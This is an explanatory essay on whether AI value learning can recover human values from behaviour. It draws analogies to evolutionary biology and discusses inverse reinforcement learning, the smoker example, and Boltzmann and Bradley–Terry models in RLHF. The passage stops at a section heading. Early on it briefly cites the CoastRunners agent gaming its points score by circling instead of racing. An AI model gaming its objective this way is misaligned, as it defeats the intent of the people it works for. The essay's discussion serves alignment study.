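# Can human values be recovered by treating humans as products of optimization?

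## Natural selection, human motives and learning values from behaviour

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that act as people would want. In one approach, value learning, a system works out what people value from evidence instead of receiving a written goal. Much of this work is preference inference, which means estimating what someone wants from what they do, choose or say. Most preference inference methods treat a person as an imperfect optimizer, someone whose behaviour aims at something and often misses. Evolutionary biologists reason in a similar way when they ask what an organ is for. They have argued since the nineteenth century about when to trust such reasoning, and their arguments bear on whether an AI system could recover human values from human behaviour.

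### Why infer goals at all

People leave things out when they write down a goal for an AI system. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a system that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its designers wanted it to race, but its goal was to score points, and it never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles. Armstrong and Mindermann expect such failures to become more frequent and more serious as AI systems take on harder tasks, up to planning cities and helping to run companies.

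Another option is to have the system copy people, which works as long as the surroundings stay the same. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts a robot that copies a driver's turns with one that learns the driver's preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs. In a new town the copied turns are useless, but the robot that learned the preference can still use it to plan a route.

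The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell argued in 2000 that a description of an agent's goal is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that even a small change in the environment, such as more randomness in the effects of actions, can spoil a copied behaviour, while the goal behind it still applies. But behaviour in one environment leaves part of the goal undetermined, and according to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an inferred goal carries over only to environments that are similar enough in the relevant respects.

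Copying also reproduces people's mistakes, which is a more important problem here. To do better than the people it learns from, a system needs information about what they were trying to do when they made those mistakes.

### A smoker who wants to stop

A woman buys a packet of cigarettes on her way to work every morning and tells her friends that she wants to stop. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a smoker like her to illustrate that a model can predict someone's behaviour well and still fail to identify what that person values.

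Her policy is the full description of what she does in each situation. She buys cigarettes at the kiosk, lights up after coffee, and quits every January but starts again around the second week. Her reward function, which nobody can see, gives each situation or action a number for how much she wants it. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "planner" for whatever turns her reward function into her policy, including her biases and mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer a reward function from an observed policy, and to do this they have to assume something about the planner.

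For example, suppose a cigarette is worth 3 to her now and the harm it does later is worth −1. She plans perfectly, so she values the cigarette at 2 overall and buys it. Suppose instead that the harm is worth −10, but her planner counts anything in the future at a tenth of its weight. The harm enters her decision as −1, so the total is again 2 and she behaves identically. She would be glad of an assistant that ordered her cigarettes in bulk in the first case, but in the second the same assistant would harm her, because each cigarette leaves her 7 worse off.

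IRL methods usually assume that people are optimal, or optimal with some noise. The most common noisy version treats a person as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she chooses better options more often than worse ones, with probability rising exponentially in their value. This allows for mistakes, but only random ones around the best choice. If a woman buys cigarettes every working day for ten years, her purchases don't look like random mistakes, so a learner using this model would infer that she likes smoking more than she minds the harm.

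Another model treats the smoker as resource-rational, meaning that she makes the best use of limited time, memory and computation. She may buy cigarettes out of routine because deciding afresh each morning would take more thought than it seems worth. This model may be more accurate for some smokers, but it is still a guess about her planner, and if the guess is wrong, the learner will attribute the error to her preferences.

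This problem is generally called misspecification, a mismatch between the model of human behaviour that a learner assumes and how people actually behave. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think some misspecification is unavoidable, because a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. They also note that how much it matters depends on what the learned reward function is for. An engineer who wants a robot to imitate a demonstrator can accept a false reward function if it produces the right movements, but someone who wants to know what the smoker values can't, however well it predicts her behaviour.

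Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that policy from that reward function. Even a complete record of everything the smoker will ever do would therefore not be enough to determine what she wants. Inferring that also requires a normative assumption about what counts as a goal and what counts as an error, which behaviour alone cannot supply. One such assumption is that what people say calmly about a habit counts for more than what they do when they feel compelled by it.

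That assumption looks attractive, and there is evidence that it would change the answer for many people. *Adult Smoking Cessation*, by VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, analysed a 2022 national survey of US adults. Among those who smoked, 67.7% wanted to quit and 53.3% had tried in the past year, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded. Smokers without a high school diploma were almost as likely to want to quit as those with a graduate degree (64.3% against 67.8%), but their success rate was 4.0%, compared with 16.8%. Smokers with graduate degrees tried more often (64.9% against 47.7%), though not by nearly enough to account for a fourfold gap. A learner that observed only who stopped would conclude that people with little schooling care much less about stopping, which their survey answers barely support.

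Survey answers need interpreting too. Lund and Saebo (2024), in *Challenges in legitimizing further measures against smoking*, object that the familiar figure of about 70% of smokers wanting to quit tends to come from a single question, often with only yes or no as possible answers. They prefer an index that combines how strongly people want to quit, whether they expect to be smoking in future, whether they have a plan, and what attempts they have made. On this index, 48% of a sample of Norwegian smokers had low or very low interest in quitting, and 33% had high or very high interest. Norway isn't the United States, and about half of Norwegian smokers smoke only occasionally, so the two sets of figures can both be right. The index also rests on the assumption that trying to quit reflects interest in quitting, so someone who longs to stop but has given up trying would presumably score lower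 than someone who keeps trying. Still, it is a fair warning against treating every smoker as someone who wants to quit but has a faulty planner, since some smokers just like smoking.

### Natural selection and what it produces

Biologists face a version of the smoker problem with every trait they study, and they have a vocabulary for it.

Natural selection occurs when organisms differ in a heritable trait that affects how many offspring they leave. The more successful variant becomes more common, without anyone planning it. When industrial pollution darkened the tree trunks of English cities, birds found pale peppered moths more easily than dark ones, and in some areas the dark form rose from rarity to over 90% of the population. When the air got cleaner, pale moths regained the advantage.

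The measure of success in natural selection is inclusive fitness, an organism's genetic contribution to later generations, including its effects on relatives. Relatives count because they carry copies of many of the same genes. A worker honeybee rarely has young of her own, and her barbed sting usually kills her when she uses it on a mammal. The sting can still increase her inclusive fitness because it defends a hive full of her relatives.

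An adaptation is a trait that exists because natural selection favoured it for some effect. The standard example is the heart's pumping. The heart also thumps, and 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) explains that, without a designer, it is hard to see how pumping could be more than one of the things a heart happens to do. Pumping is the heart's function because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, which is part of why hearts exist today. The thumping made no such contribution, so *Function and Teleology* argues that there is no sense in which the heart is there because of its sounds.

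The thump is therefore a by-product, a trait that exists as a side effect of other traits and was not itself selected for. The colour of blood is another example. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, is an adaptation, but NCSE's *Misconception Monday* describes the redness as a side effect of its chemistry. Biologists also call by-products spandrels, an architectural word for the spaces left over beside an arch, which Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed in 1979 to criticise careless explanations by selection. A by-product can be useful, as heart sounds have been to doctors for centuries, but this doesn't make diagnosis the function of the sound.

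Selection also leaves some randomness. *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) divides the features of living things into adaptations, their by-products and noise.

Evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that served fitness in past environments works badly in the present one. A hedgehog rolls up when it meets a fox, and it does the same when it meets a car. Curling is still as much an adaptation as the heart is, but a naturalist who had only watched hedgehogs on roads would struggle to work out what it was for, and might call it a malfunction. Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins (2006), in *Adaptationism*, describe how researchers who study the evolution of human behaviour now try to guard against this error. An adaptive explanation has to refer to the conditions in which most human evolution took place, and a trait's value in modern life is irrelevant to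 how it arose.

There are long-standing disputes over how many traits are adaptations and whether biologists should start by assuming that a given trait is one. Adaptationism is a family of views that give natural selection the central role in explaining traits. Its opponents, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* calls pluralists, give more weight to historical accident and to genetic and developmental limits on selection.

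### The same inference twice

Biologists and value learners both assume that something optimized what they observe, and work back to what it was optimized for. A biologist studying an unexplained organ assumes that selection shaped it and asks what effect would have made it worth having, while a value learner assumes that a planner produced a person's behaviour and asks what reward function would have made it worth doing. Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins describe optimality analysis, a set of tools in biology that assumes selection will generally produce the best possible solution to a problem. The simplest IRL methods make a similar simplification by assuming that the person acts in the best possible way for their reward function.

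The philosopher Daniel Dennett saw the likeness long before anyone proposed it as a way to align AI. In *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983), he recommended that students of animal behaviour interpret creatures such as vervet monkeys as having beliefs and goals, and he held that the method's assumptions ally it directly with adaptationism in biology. He defended both, and thought the pitfalls of using either carelessly were no fundamental objection.

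If inferring a person's motives from her behaviour is like inferring what a trait was selected for, the two inferences should fail in similar ways. Some of what a smoker does may be a side effect of how her mind works that serves none of her goals. Some may be a response that suited her ancestors' surroundings but misfires near a kiosk selling cigarettes. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method that models her as a noisy optimizer attributes all her behaviour to either goals or random error, so it will tend to count whatever she does regularly as a goal.

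Learning values from behaviour is harder than explaining a biological trait in one way and easier in another. It is harder because a biologist already knows that selection rewards inclusive fitness and only has to find out how the trait contributed to it, while the value learner has to find out what is being rewarded. It is easier because the value learner can ask the smoker why they smoke, although the answer may not be reliable.

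Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that the two inferences can be combined by using biology to specify the planner. Many of the smoker's apparent biases might turn out to be resource-rational in the environments where her ancestors lived, and a learner that knew this could allow for them. But doing this in practice seems extremely difficult, they write, and it assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case". A system that confuses what selection favoured with what a person wants could describe the smoker's history correctly and still get her values wrong.

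So we need to find out which human traits a value learner would mistake for goals when they are really by-products or responses to environments that no longer exist. We also need to find out how much these mistakes would distort the preferences it infers.

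## Which process's goals an evolved person carries

A learner can mistake a habit for a goal only if there is some fact about what the person's goals are. At least three processes have shaped every adult, and they favour different things, so calling people products of optimization doesn't settle what their goals are.

A couple might use contraception for six years, have two children, and then go back to using it. Natural selection works over hundreds or thousands of generations and favours whatever raises inclusive fitness. A learner that assumed the couple wanted what selection favours would infer that they want descendants, and would have to count their years of contraception as a mistake.

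Lifetime learning is much faster. Some events, such as pain, a friendly touch or eating when hungry, set off innate brain signals that make a person either more or less likely to repeat what they just did. Each signal takes moments, and the habits build up over years. A learner that tried to infer the goals of this process would recover a list of things the couple's brains reward, probably including sex and, later on, a baby's smile. It would treat contraception as a sensible way to get one of these rewards without the work of raising another child.

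People also deliberate by talking things over, copying those they admire, and dropping plans they can't defend. A decision may take an evening, though the norms behind it may have taken centuries to form. This process keeps whatever a person still accepts after thinking and arguing about it in the terms her culture supplies. A learner that inferred goals from this process would conclude that the couple wanted two children, but not until they could afford a bigger flat, which is probably what the couple would say themselves.

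The processes depend on each other, since selection shaped the reward signals and deliberation starts from learned motives. But an assistant that took the couple's goals from selection might hide their contraceptives, while one that took their goals from deliberation would remind them to buy more.

### Executing adaptations

Some researchers have defended the view that organisms pursue fitness. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) quote Robin Dunbar's suggestion that a species' varied social strategies all express one underlying rule, such as rearing as many offspring to maturity as possible. They also quote Austin Hughes, who thought that a biological explanation of a widespread behaviour must refer to what the behaviour contributes to inclusive fitness now.

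Tooby and Cosmides, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, reply that this gets the causes wrong. A person's genes spread because of what they did for her ancestors, and the conditions of her own life had no part in that. If her behaviour raises her fitness today other than by luck, she must have some mechanism that raised fitness in the past, and the present must resemble the past in whatever way the mechanism depends on. Past effects on fitness explain why she has the mechanism, and the argument doesn't require her to represent fitness in her head.

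They suspect that people mistake evolution's "goal" for the organism's because both levels involve feedback: selection keeps what works, and some psychological mechanisms steer behaviour towards a goal. In later work they described organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Their reason, quoted in the LessWrong wiki's *Adaptation executors*, is that selection cannot detect an individual's particular situation and tailor its behaviour to it.

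The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized the phrase among people who work on alignment. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (Yudkowsky, 2007) separates four things that people conflate under the word "purpose": an object's cause, shape, consequences and meaning. A screwdriver's cause is a designer who imagined it turning screws. Its shape is all that the object itself contains. Its consequences may include a cut hand, and its meaning depends on the user, who may be a child using it as a chisel. A taste bud's cause is a long history of ancestors, and its shape is a sensor wired to circuitry that reinforces eating. Yudkowsky writes that the meaning of eating chocolate is between you and your moral philosophy.

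This distinction is useful for value learning because a preference inference method uses consequences as its data and is meant to recover something like meaning. Evolutionary biology can supply the cause, and perhaps some of the shape, but the method wasn't built to find either of these.

Contraception is the usual test of whether people pursue fitness. Someone who did would use it only when fewer births led to more surviving descendants. A healthy man with that aim would also donate sperm as often as clinics allowed, and very few men do. Contraception makes sense if people instead act on separate adaptations, including a desire for sex, because it lets them satisfy that desire without conceiving.

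The desire for sex was never enough to produce descendants. A newborn needs years of care, and ancestral parents who didn't want a child could withhold it. In fieldwork among the Ayoreo foragers of Bolivia, Bugos and McCarthy (1984) found that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers tend to want fewer children than farmers do, because foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp, while farmers can put children to work. So limiting family size is old, and a modern couple with two children may be acting on much the same mixture of desires as their ancestors.

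Using contraception also doesn't always lower fitness. Where children are expensive to raise, parents who have two and invest heavily in them might end up with more grandchildren than parents who have six. But this argument can't plausibly cover people who want no children, or rich couples who stop at one. Even where it holds, Tooby and Cosmides would say that the match between behaviour and fitness still needs explaining, and that the explanation is an adaptation that still happens to work. Contraception therefore counts strongly against the idea that people pursue fitness, but it is poor evidence that they have abandoned the more specific things selection led them to want.

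### Why selection favoured wants for food and sex

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, explain why selection didn't produce creatures that want only descendants and work out the rest for themselves. They use an economic model of an agent that makes a single choice.

The agent can accept an option, such as eating food that a rival is guarding, or reject it. It succeeds, meaning it lives long enough to reproduce, with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. It doesn't know *p* or *q*, but it receives a noisy signal about each and uses the same rule to turn both signals into estimates. The model uses a single rule because no real brain starts with the right background statistics for every situation it will meet.

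Success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0. Accepting may also have its own utility *y*, which here is the pleasure of eating. The agent accepts whenever *y* plus its estimate of *p* exceeds its estimate of *q*. Mutations vary *y*, and the agents whose *y* leads to the most successes come to dominate the population.

Write Δ for the true advantage of accepting, *p* − *q*, and δ for the agent's estimate of that advantage. The agent is undecided when δ = −*y*, and Samuelson and Swinkels show that the best value of *y* satisfies

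E[Δ | δ = −*y*] = 0.

When the agent can't decide, the two options should be equally good on average. An agent that reads its signals correctly is already undecided in the right cases, so its best *y* is zero. It would eat only because it understood that eating leads to descendants, and a fondness for food would make its decisions worse. An agent that misreads its signals when it is undecided does better if it likes or dislikes eating for its own sake.

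In one example, the chance of success without food, *q*, is always one in three, but the agent's impression of it is random and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent sees the chance of success from eating, *p*, exactly, and *p* is also spread evenly from 0 to 1. Without any taste for food, the agent succeeds half the time. The best taste for food, *y* = 1/3, raises its success rate to about 52.5%. An agent that knew *q* would reach about 55.6%, so liking food recovers a bit less than half of the success rate lost to ignorance.

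Knowledge would be better, then, but it is much harder to evolve. If some people like carrots a little more than others do, selection can favour whichever taste works best, however complicated the route from carrots to descendants. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take trial and error over a far larger space of possible brains. People can't learn enough from experience either. Samuelson and Swinkels cite the economist Arthur Robson's point that someone who had to judge foods by their effect on the number of her descendants would have far too few descendants to learn from. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a seminar abstract from Simon Fraser University, describes the result as a division of information. A long evolutionary history has established that food is good, and the individual knows where the food is, so if she wants food and acts on what she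 knows, her choice uses both kinds of information.

If this is roughly right, a person wants food and sex for their own sake, and a learner that treated them only as means to reproduction would be wrong about her. The model also implies that how strongly people want something is not a reliable guide to its importance, because the strength of a want reflects the error that agents make when they are undecided. Courtship may matter greatly to fitness, but it needs no utility of its own if the agent likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it. Other urges are strong because the agent's own judgement is of so little use. Nobody can go more than a few seconds without wanting to blink, and Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is because people almost never have reliable information that not blinking is a good idea.

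They also explain a temptation that many people would call irrational. Their agent may have good information about whether a hunting trip is dangerous but poor information about whether to pass up a steak already in front of it, because famines are too rare to learn about. A single fixed liking for steak can't suit both cases. If it is strong, the agent goes on reckless hunts, and if it is weak, the agent turns down food it may need. The agent does better with a moderate liking for steak plus some discomfort at leaving a visible steak uneaten. The same pattern appears with a bowl of cashews before dinner. The best outcome is for someone to take the bowl away, the next best is to eat the nuts, and the worst is to sit looking at them.

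A learner that gives cashews one fixed value can't account for a man who hides them in the pantry but eats them whenever they are on the table, so it might classify one of the two behaviours as a mistake. Samuelson and Swinkels hold that the conflict is a useful feature and would exist even in the environment where it evolved. On their account, neither behaviour is a mistake by evolutionary standards, though the man himself may still regard his snacking as one.

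Choices may even overstate how good things will feel. Psychologists report that the utilities driving people's decisions routinely exceed the utilities they later experience, and Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, argue that this gap may itself be a solution to an evolutionary design problem. An inverse reinforcement learning method that worked perfectly on the couple's choices would recover the utility that drives their decisions, which is the wrong one if they care more about how their lives actually feel.

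### Rational for whom

Some of the hope for inferring values from evolution seems to rest on the ambiguity of the word "rational". In 2006 Alex Kacelnik, who studies animal decision-making, distinguished three meanings. Philosophers and psychologists call a belief or action rational when it comes from sound reasoning, whatever its results. Economists call choices rational when they are consistent enough to count as maximizing some utility function, whichever one it is. Biologists can call behaviour rational when it maximizes inclusive fitness in the circumstances in which it evolved.

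Someone can easily meet one standard and fail another. A man who always prefers fishing to fatherhood may fully meet the economist's standard while leaving no descendants. A honeybee that dies defending her hive meets the biological standard without any reasoning. A woman who carefully weighs the evidence on whether to have children, but reaches a different conclusion every month, would be reasonable by the philosopher's standard and inconsistent by the economist's. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2006) comments on work by Kacelnik, Schuck-Paim and Pompilio, which found that animals can behave adaptively while violating the economists' axioms, and can satisfy the axioms without behaving adaptively.

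Most IRL methods rely on the economists' meaning, but evidence that a human tendency is adaptive supports only the biologists' meaning. It doesn't show that people with the tendency choose consistently, so it can't justify modelling them as maximizers of a stable reward function. For example, the wants of the man with the cashews may have served his ancestors very well, but no fixed ranking of snacks describes his choices.

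### A proposal to define values as adaptations

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (Dearnaley, 2025) nevertheless gives evolution the central role. Dearnaley imagines AI systems that are aligned enough to want to learn human values, and that ask for a definition of "human values". The best-known answer is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. Dearnaley finds this too vague, because nobody can say whether the extrapolation would settle on a single result.

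He would tell the AI systems that human values are the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved as a social species. These include liking flowers, parks, honesty and temperatures around 75°F. Some serve the individual, like wanting all the money in every bank vault in town. Others are evolved compromises that let people live together, like accepting that most of that money belongs to other people.

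Dearnaley expects these adaptations to provide only an approximate partial ordering of outcomes, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Evolved moral intuitions clearly oppose AI killing everyone, and they favour fairness. They allow a range of answers on the balance between individual rights and group cohesion, and they offer little or no guidance on the geography of Jupiter's moons. Many different utility functions fit such an ordering, though one that values only paperclips does not. Assuming a partial ordering seems more realistic than assuming that everyone ranks every outcome, and it would stop a learner from inventing preferences where people have none.

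The definition appeals to value learning mainly because it could provide a theory of error. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes, so any principled account of when people go wrong would be valuable. Dearnaley argues that human values are good but imperfect adaptations to the life of Stone Age hunter-gatherers in Africa, and he expects them to misfire more as conditions move away from that. He admits that evolutionary psychology is nowhere near mature enough to supply the details, and that much of it is hypotheses that are easier to invent than to test.

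But a learner that knows a want is maladaptive still has to decide what to do about it. Dearnaley expects AI systems to ask this about people who love sugar and fat and then get diabetes. The systems could respect the want as it is, respect the want people would have if they had evolved for modern conditions, or find some compromise. Evolutionary psychology, he says, doesn't really answer the question. He notes that societies mostly let people do as they like when the stakes are low, and turn to warning labels, nudges and shame when the stakes rise. He ends up proposing something close to CEV, in which the AI should discuss with people what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were also more evolved, though perhaps only up to a point.

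The extra clause about being more evolved raises a problem that Dearnaley doesn't discuss. A species that evolved for long enough alongside reliable contraception would probably come to want children much more strongly, because the people who wanted them most would have left the most descendants. By that standard, the couple from the start of this section would be making an error by having only two children. Hardly anyone who wants an AI system to help with diabetes also wants it to correct the couple's choice. The people with diabetes count as making a mistake because they want to stay alive and healthy, a standard that comes from their other wants and their own reflection.

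One reader of the post objected that human values are incoherent, since people's wants conflict and politics often divides them about evenly. Dearnaley answered that his definition covers only what the great majority share. That answer is consistent, but it leaves the learner without guidance on many of the questions people most want settled. He also hasn't said what should happen if a few per cent of people turn out to carry different genetic variants and have different values.

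The same reader thought that values drawn from evolutionary psychology would favour one's own tribe, because concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley agreed that this was true on the savannah. But he replied that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear-armed alliances, it makes sense to treat the whole species as the tribe, and the old habit of assuming that a tribe is small has become maladaptive. That may be true, but the reply overrules an evolved preference because of its consequences, so it depends mostly on a judgement about which consequences matter. Someone who preferred the tribal instinct could use the same theory to explain universal concern as a misfiring of that instinct.

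Another reader saw the proposal as continuous with CEV because it needs extrapolation as soon as conditions change. Dearnaley largely agreed, and said that calling it an alternative to CEV was an oversimplification. He regards the willingness to reflect on one's values and revise them as itself an evolved human value, so CEV describes one part of the answer. But people rely on that part to decide what to do with all their other values whenever those conflict or misfire. Whether a want's evolutionary origin gives it any authority is a separate question.

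### Selection, reward signals and learning

A different objection is that selection is the wrong process to study. Selection acted on genes that build a learning system and the reward signals that drive it, not directly on anyone's values. Values form as that system learns from experience. If we knew everything about a woman's reward signals, how she learns and what she has lived through, we would learn nothing more about her values by studying her ancestors.

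The alignment researchers who argue this way mainly want to predict how AI systems acquire goals, but the argument applies equally to people. It also explains why nobody is born wanting inclusive fitness. No ancestor had the concept, so ancestors didn't differ in how much they cared about it, and selection had no variation to act on. People come to value things they meet and can form an idea of, such as dogs or particular friends. Learning is also easier to study than evolution. Researchers can observe billions of people learning and run experiments on some of them, whereas human evolution happened once, and the details of ancestral environments are uncertain.

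Others doubt that selection has a goal for anyone to inherit. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths starts with 100 of them, carrying 120 copies of a gene variant for pale wings and 80 of a variant for dark wings. She lets only the palest breed, and each breeding moth passes on 100 gene copies. The next generation has 5,400 copies of the pale variant and 2,600 of the dark one. Dividing by the starting numbers gives fitnesses of 45 and 32.5. The breeder was optimizing for pale wings, and the two fitnesses measure how strongly she favoured them. It would be strange to say that she was optimizing for fitness. On this view, birds that eat pale moths because they are easier to see on sooty trees are likewise optimizing for dark wings, and fitness measures how strongly selection acts, whatever the trait.

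This usefully corrects the picture of evolution as an engineer with a specification. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. When some bushes grow trunks and shade out their neighbours, trees take over, and once every plant is a tree, they all put energy into wood that could have gone into fruit. The comparison with the breeder is imperfect, though, because she could have preferred dark moths for no reason. Among England's peppered moths, survival and reproduction explain why the favoured colour changed with pollution, so they are closer to a constant target than either colour is. This difference matters less for value learning than it might seem, because on both accounts people inherited a collection of particular wants, none of which is a want for fitness.

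The case for still studying selection is that something has to determine what an creature finds rewarding. The world contains food and predators, but they don't come marked as good or bad. David Ackley and Michael Littman showed this in a 1991 simulation in which each creature had one neural network that chose its actions and another that evaluated its situation. The creatures learned to do whatever the second network scored highly, and their genes fixed that network's settings. In the first generations most of these evaluations were terrible, so some creatures got steadily better at running towards predators. Good evaluations appeared only because creatures with bad ones died out.

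Some rewards could hardly have arisen except through evolution. An animal can't learn from experience to avoid mating with its siblings, because the harm appears in its descendants, and many animals die before their young hatch. Biologists who take the gene's-eye view treat each adaptation as if it revealed a preference of the genes, though they know genes have no preferences. They use this view to predict which rewards an animal is likely to have. They expect many specialized rewards for food, mates, danger and kin, where a learner might have assumed a few simple ones.

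These positions are more compatible than their defenders sometimes suggest. Complete knowledge of someone's reward signals would make her evolutionary history redundant, but nobody has that knowledge, so the history is still evidence about what the signals are likely to be. For instance, a value learner can use it to expect that a parent's concern for her child is a want in its own right, not a way of securing care in old age. This doesn't imply that she wants whatever made the concern spread.

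Her reward signals don't settle what she wants either. Suppose she could press a button that would stimulate her brain's reward circuitry as strongly as possible for the rest of her life, but would also kill her brother. Most people would refuse, but a learner that took reward as her goal would press the button for her. She learned to love her brother partly because his company was rewarding, but she now cares about him and not about the reward. Similarly, her ancestors' desires spread because of their effect on fitness, but they weren't desires for fitness.

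That leaves what she accepts on reflection as the best available target, with the other two processes as evidence about it. This target is messier than fitness or reward because her reflection draws on whatever her culture has taught her, she can use it to rationalize a habit as easily as to criticize one, and it only partly controls what she does. Her behaviour results from reflection, habit and impulse together, so a learner that watches it must assume something about how they combine before it can infer anything from it.

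## Inferring preferences from people who make mistakes

Anyone who tries to infer what a person wants from her behaviour faces two unknowns. One is her reward function, *R*, and the other is her planner, *p*, which turns *R* into behaviour. Bayes' rule gives the standard way to estimate both together:

P(*R*, *p* | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | *R*, *p*) × P(*R*, *p*)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior, how plausible each pair of reward function and planner was before the learner observed anything. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that reward function and planner would behave as this person did. The learner multiplies the two for every pair and rescales the results to add up to 1. It then sums over all planners to get the probability of a particular reward function.

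A person's behaviour affects the inference only through the likelihood. If two pairs of planner and reward function make the same predictions, more observation will not change the odds between them, so those odds depend only on the prior. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods avoid this problem by fixing the planner in advance, which amounts to a prior that gives one planner a probability of 1.

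### Models of the planner

The simplest model assumes that a person always takes the action with the highest *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total value she can expect from taking action *a* in situation *s*, including everything that follows from it. This model can't explain a smoker who buys cigarettes on nine mornings out of ten, in what looks like the same situation, unless she is exactly indifferent between buying and not buying. It also leaves too many possible reward functions, since even one that gives zero to everything makes every action optimal. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the first IRL methods chose among them by picking the reward function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin.

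The Boltzmann-rational model allows for lapses. It gives each action the probability

P(*a* | *s*) = exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions *a*′ open to her. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect optimality. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that in economic models people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random only because the observer can't see all their reasons. On the one morning in ten when the smoker walks past the kiosk, she may have a sore throat that the observer doesn't know about. Both interpretations assign the same probability to everything she does, so calling that morning's choice a "mistake" is itself an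 interpretation.

Neither reading allows for errors that consistently go in the same direction. Evans and colleagues therefore gave their learner a family of planners with particular biases, and had it infer the biases and the preferences together. One of the biases was hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of anything *d* days away by 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* measures impatience. With *k* = 1, someone prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because a one-day delay halves the value of the $110 to $55. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day comes she changes her mind and takes the $100.

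Their examples involve people walking to lunch. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she is a hyperbolic discounter who didn't foresee the temptation, she probably prefers the café, since otherwise she would not have headed that way. Beth foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. But if a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed, so the learner has to consider false beliefs as well.

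In another example, the walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. The model with biases assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, which rose when Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of very noisy choices. They also asked 120 people to explain walks like Alice's and Beth's, after showing them earlier days on which the walker had chosen the café. The participants rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. This is evidence that the model's inferences about others resemble people's, although people's inferences could be wrong in the same way.

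A list of biases depends on the quality of the psychology behind it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, worry that such a list will leave out important biases, and they prefer to derive biases from a general principle, resource rationality. A resource-rational planner maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for the thinking needed to get it. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes this as putting cognitive costs explicitly into the agent's utility function. In an example from *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025), someone who looks for his phone in odd places may be searching as well as anyone could with a faded memory of where he left it.

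### What the training of language models assumes

The training of current language models relies on the Boltzmann model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score answers from these comparisons, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the usual assumption about the people who make the comparisons. If the two answers are really worth *r*₁ and *r*₂ to them, then

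P(they prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. Developers typically use one fixed β for every person and comparison. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the model implies that only differences in reward matter and that preferences aren't circular, and real people violate both conditions. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but its derivation in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) starts from the same formula.

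Even someone who accepts the formula has to decide what its rewards refer to. Before Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), researchers who inferred rewards from people's preferences between pairs of short clips of behaviour had nearly always assumed that people compare the total reward within each clip. For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't hit yet, and the other a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The usual assumption predicts that people will prefer the first clip, because the scrape is the only bad thing that happens in either. Knox and colleagues assumed instead that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour, and this predicted real people's preferences better.

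Horter and colleagues try to correct for bias by letting β vary. They built training data in which an answer showing a known cognitive bias beat the correct answer in three comparisons out of four. With β fixed at 1, a reward model that fitted these data exactly would score the biased answer higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Horter and colleagues used a language model to estimate how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and lowered β for the likely ones so that they counted for less. The resulting models chose the unbiased answer more often. But the test questions had an independent standard of correctness. No such standard exists for whether a particular woman should smoke, so marking some of her choices as biased requires a normative assumption.

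### A choice made 90% of the time

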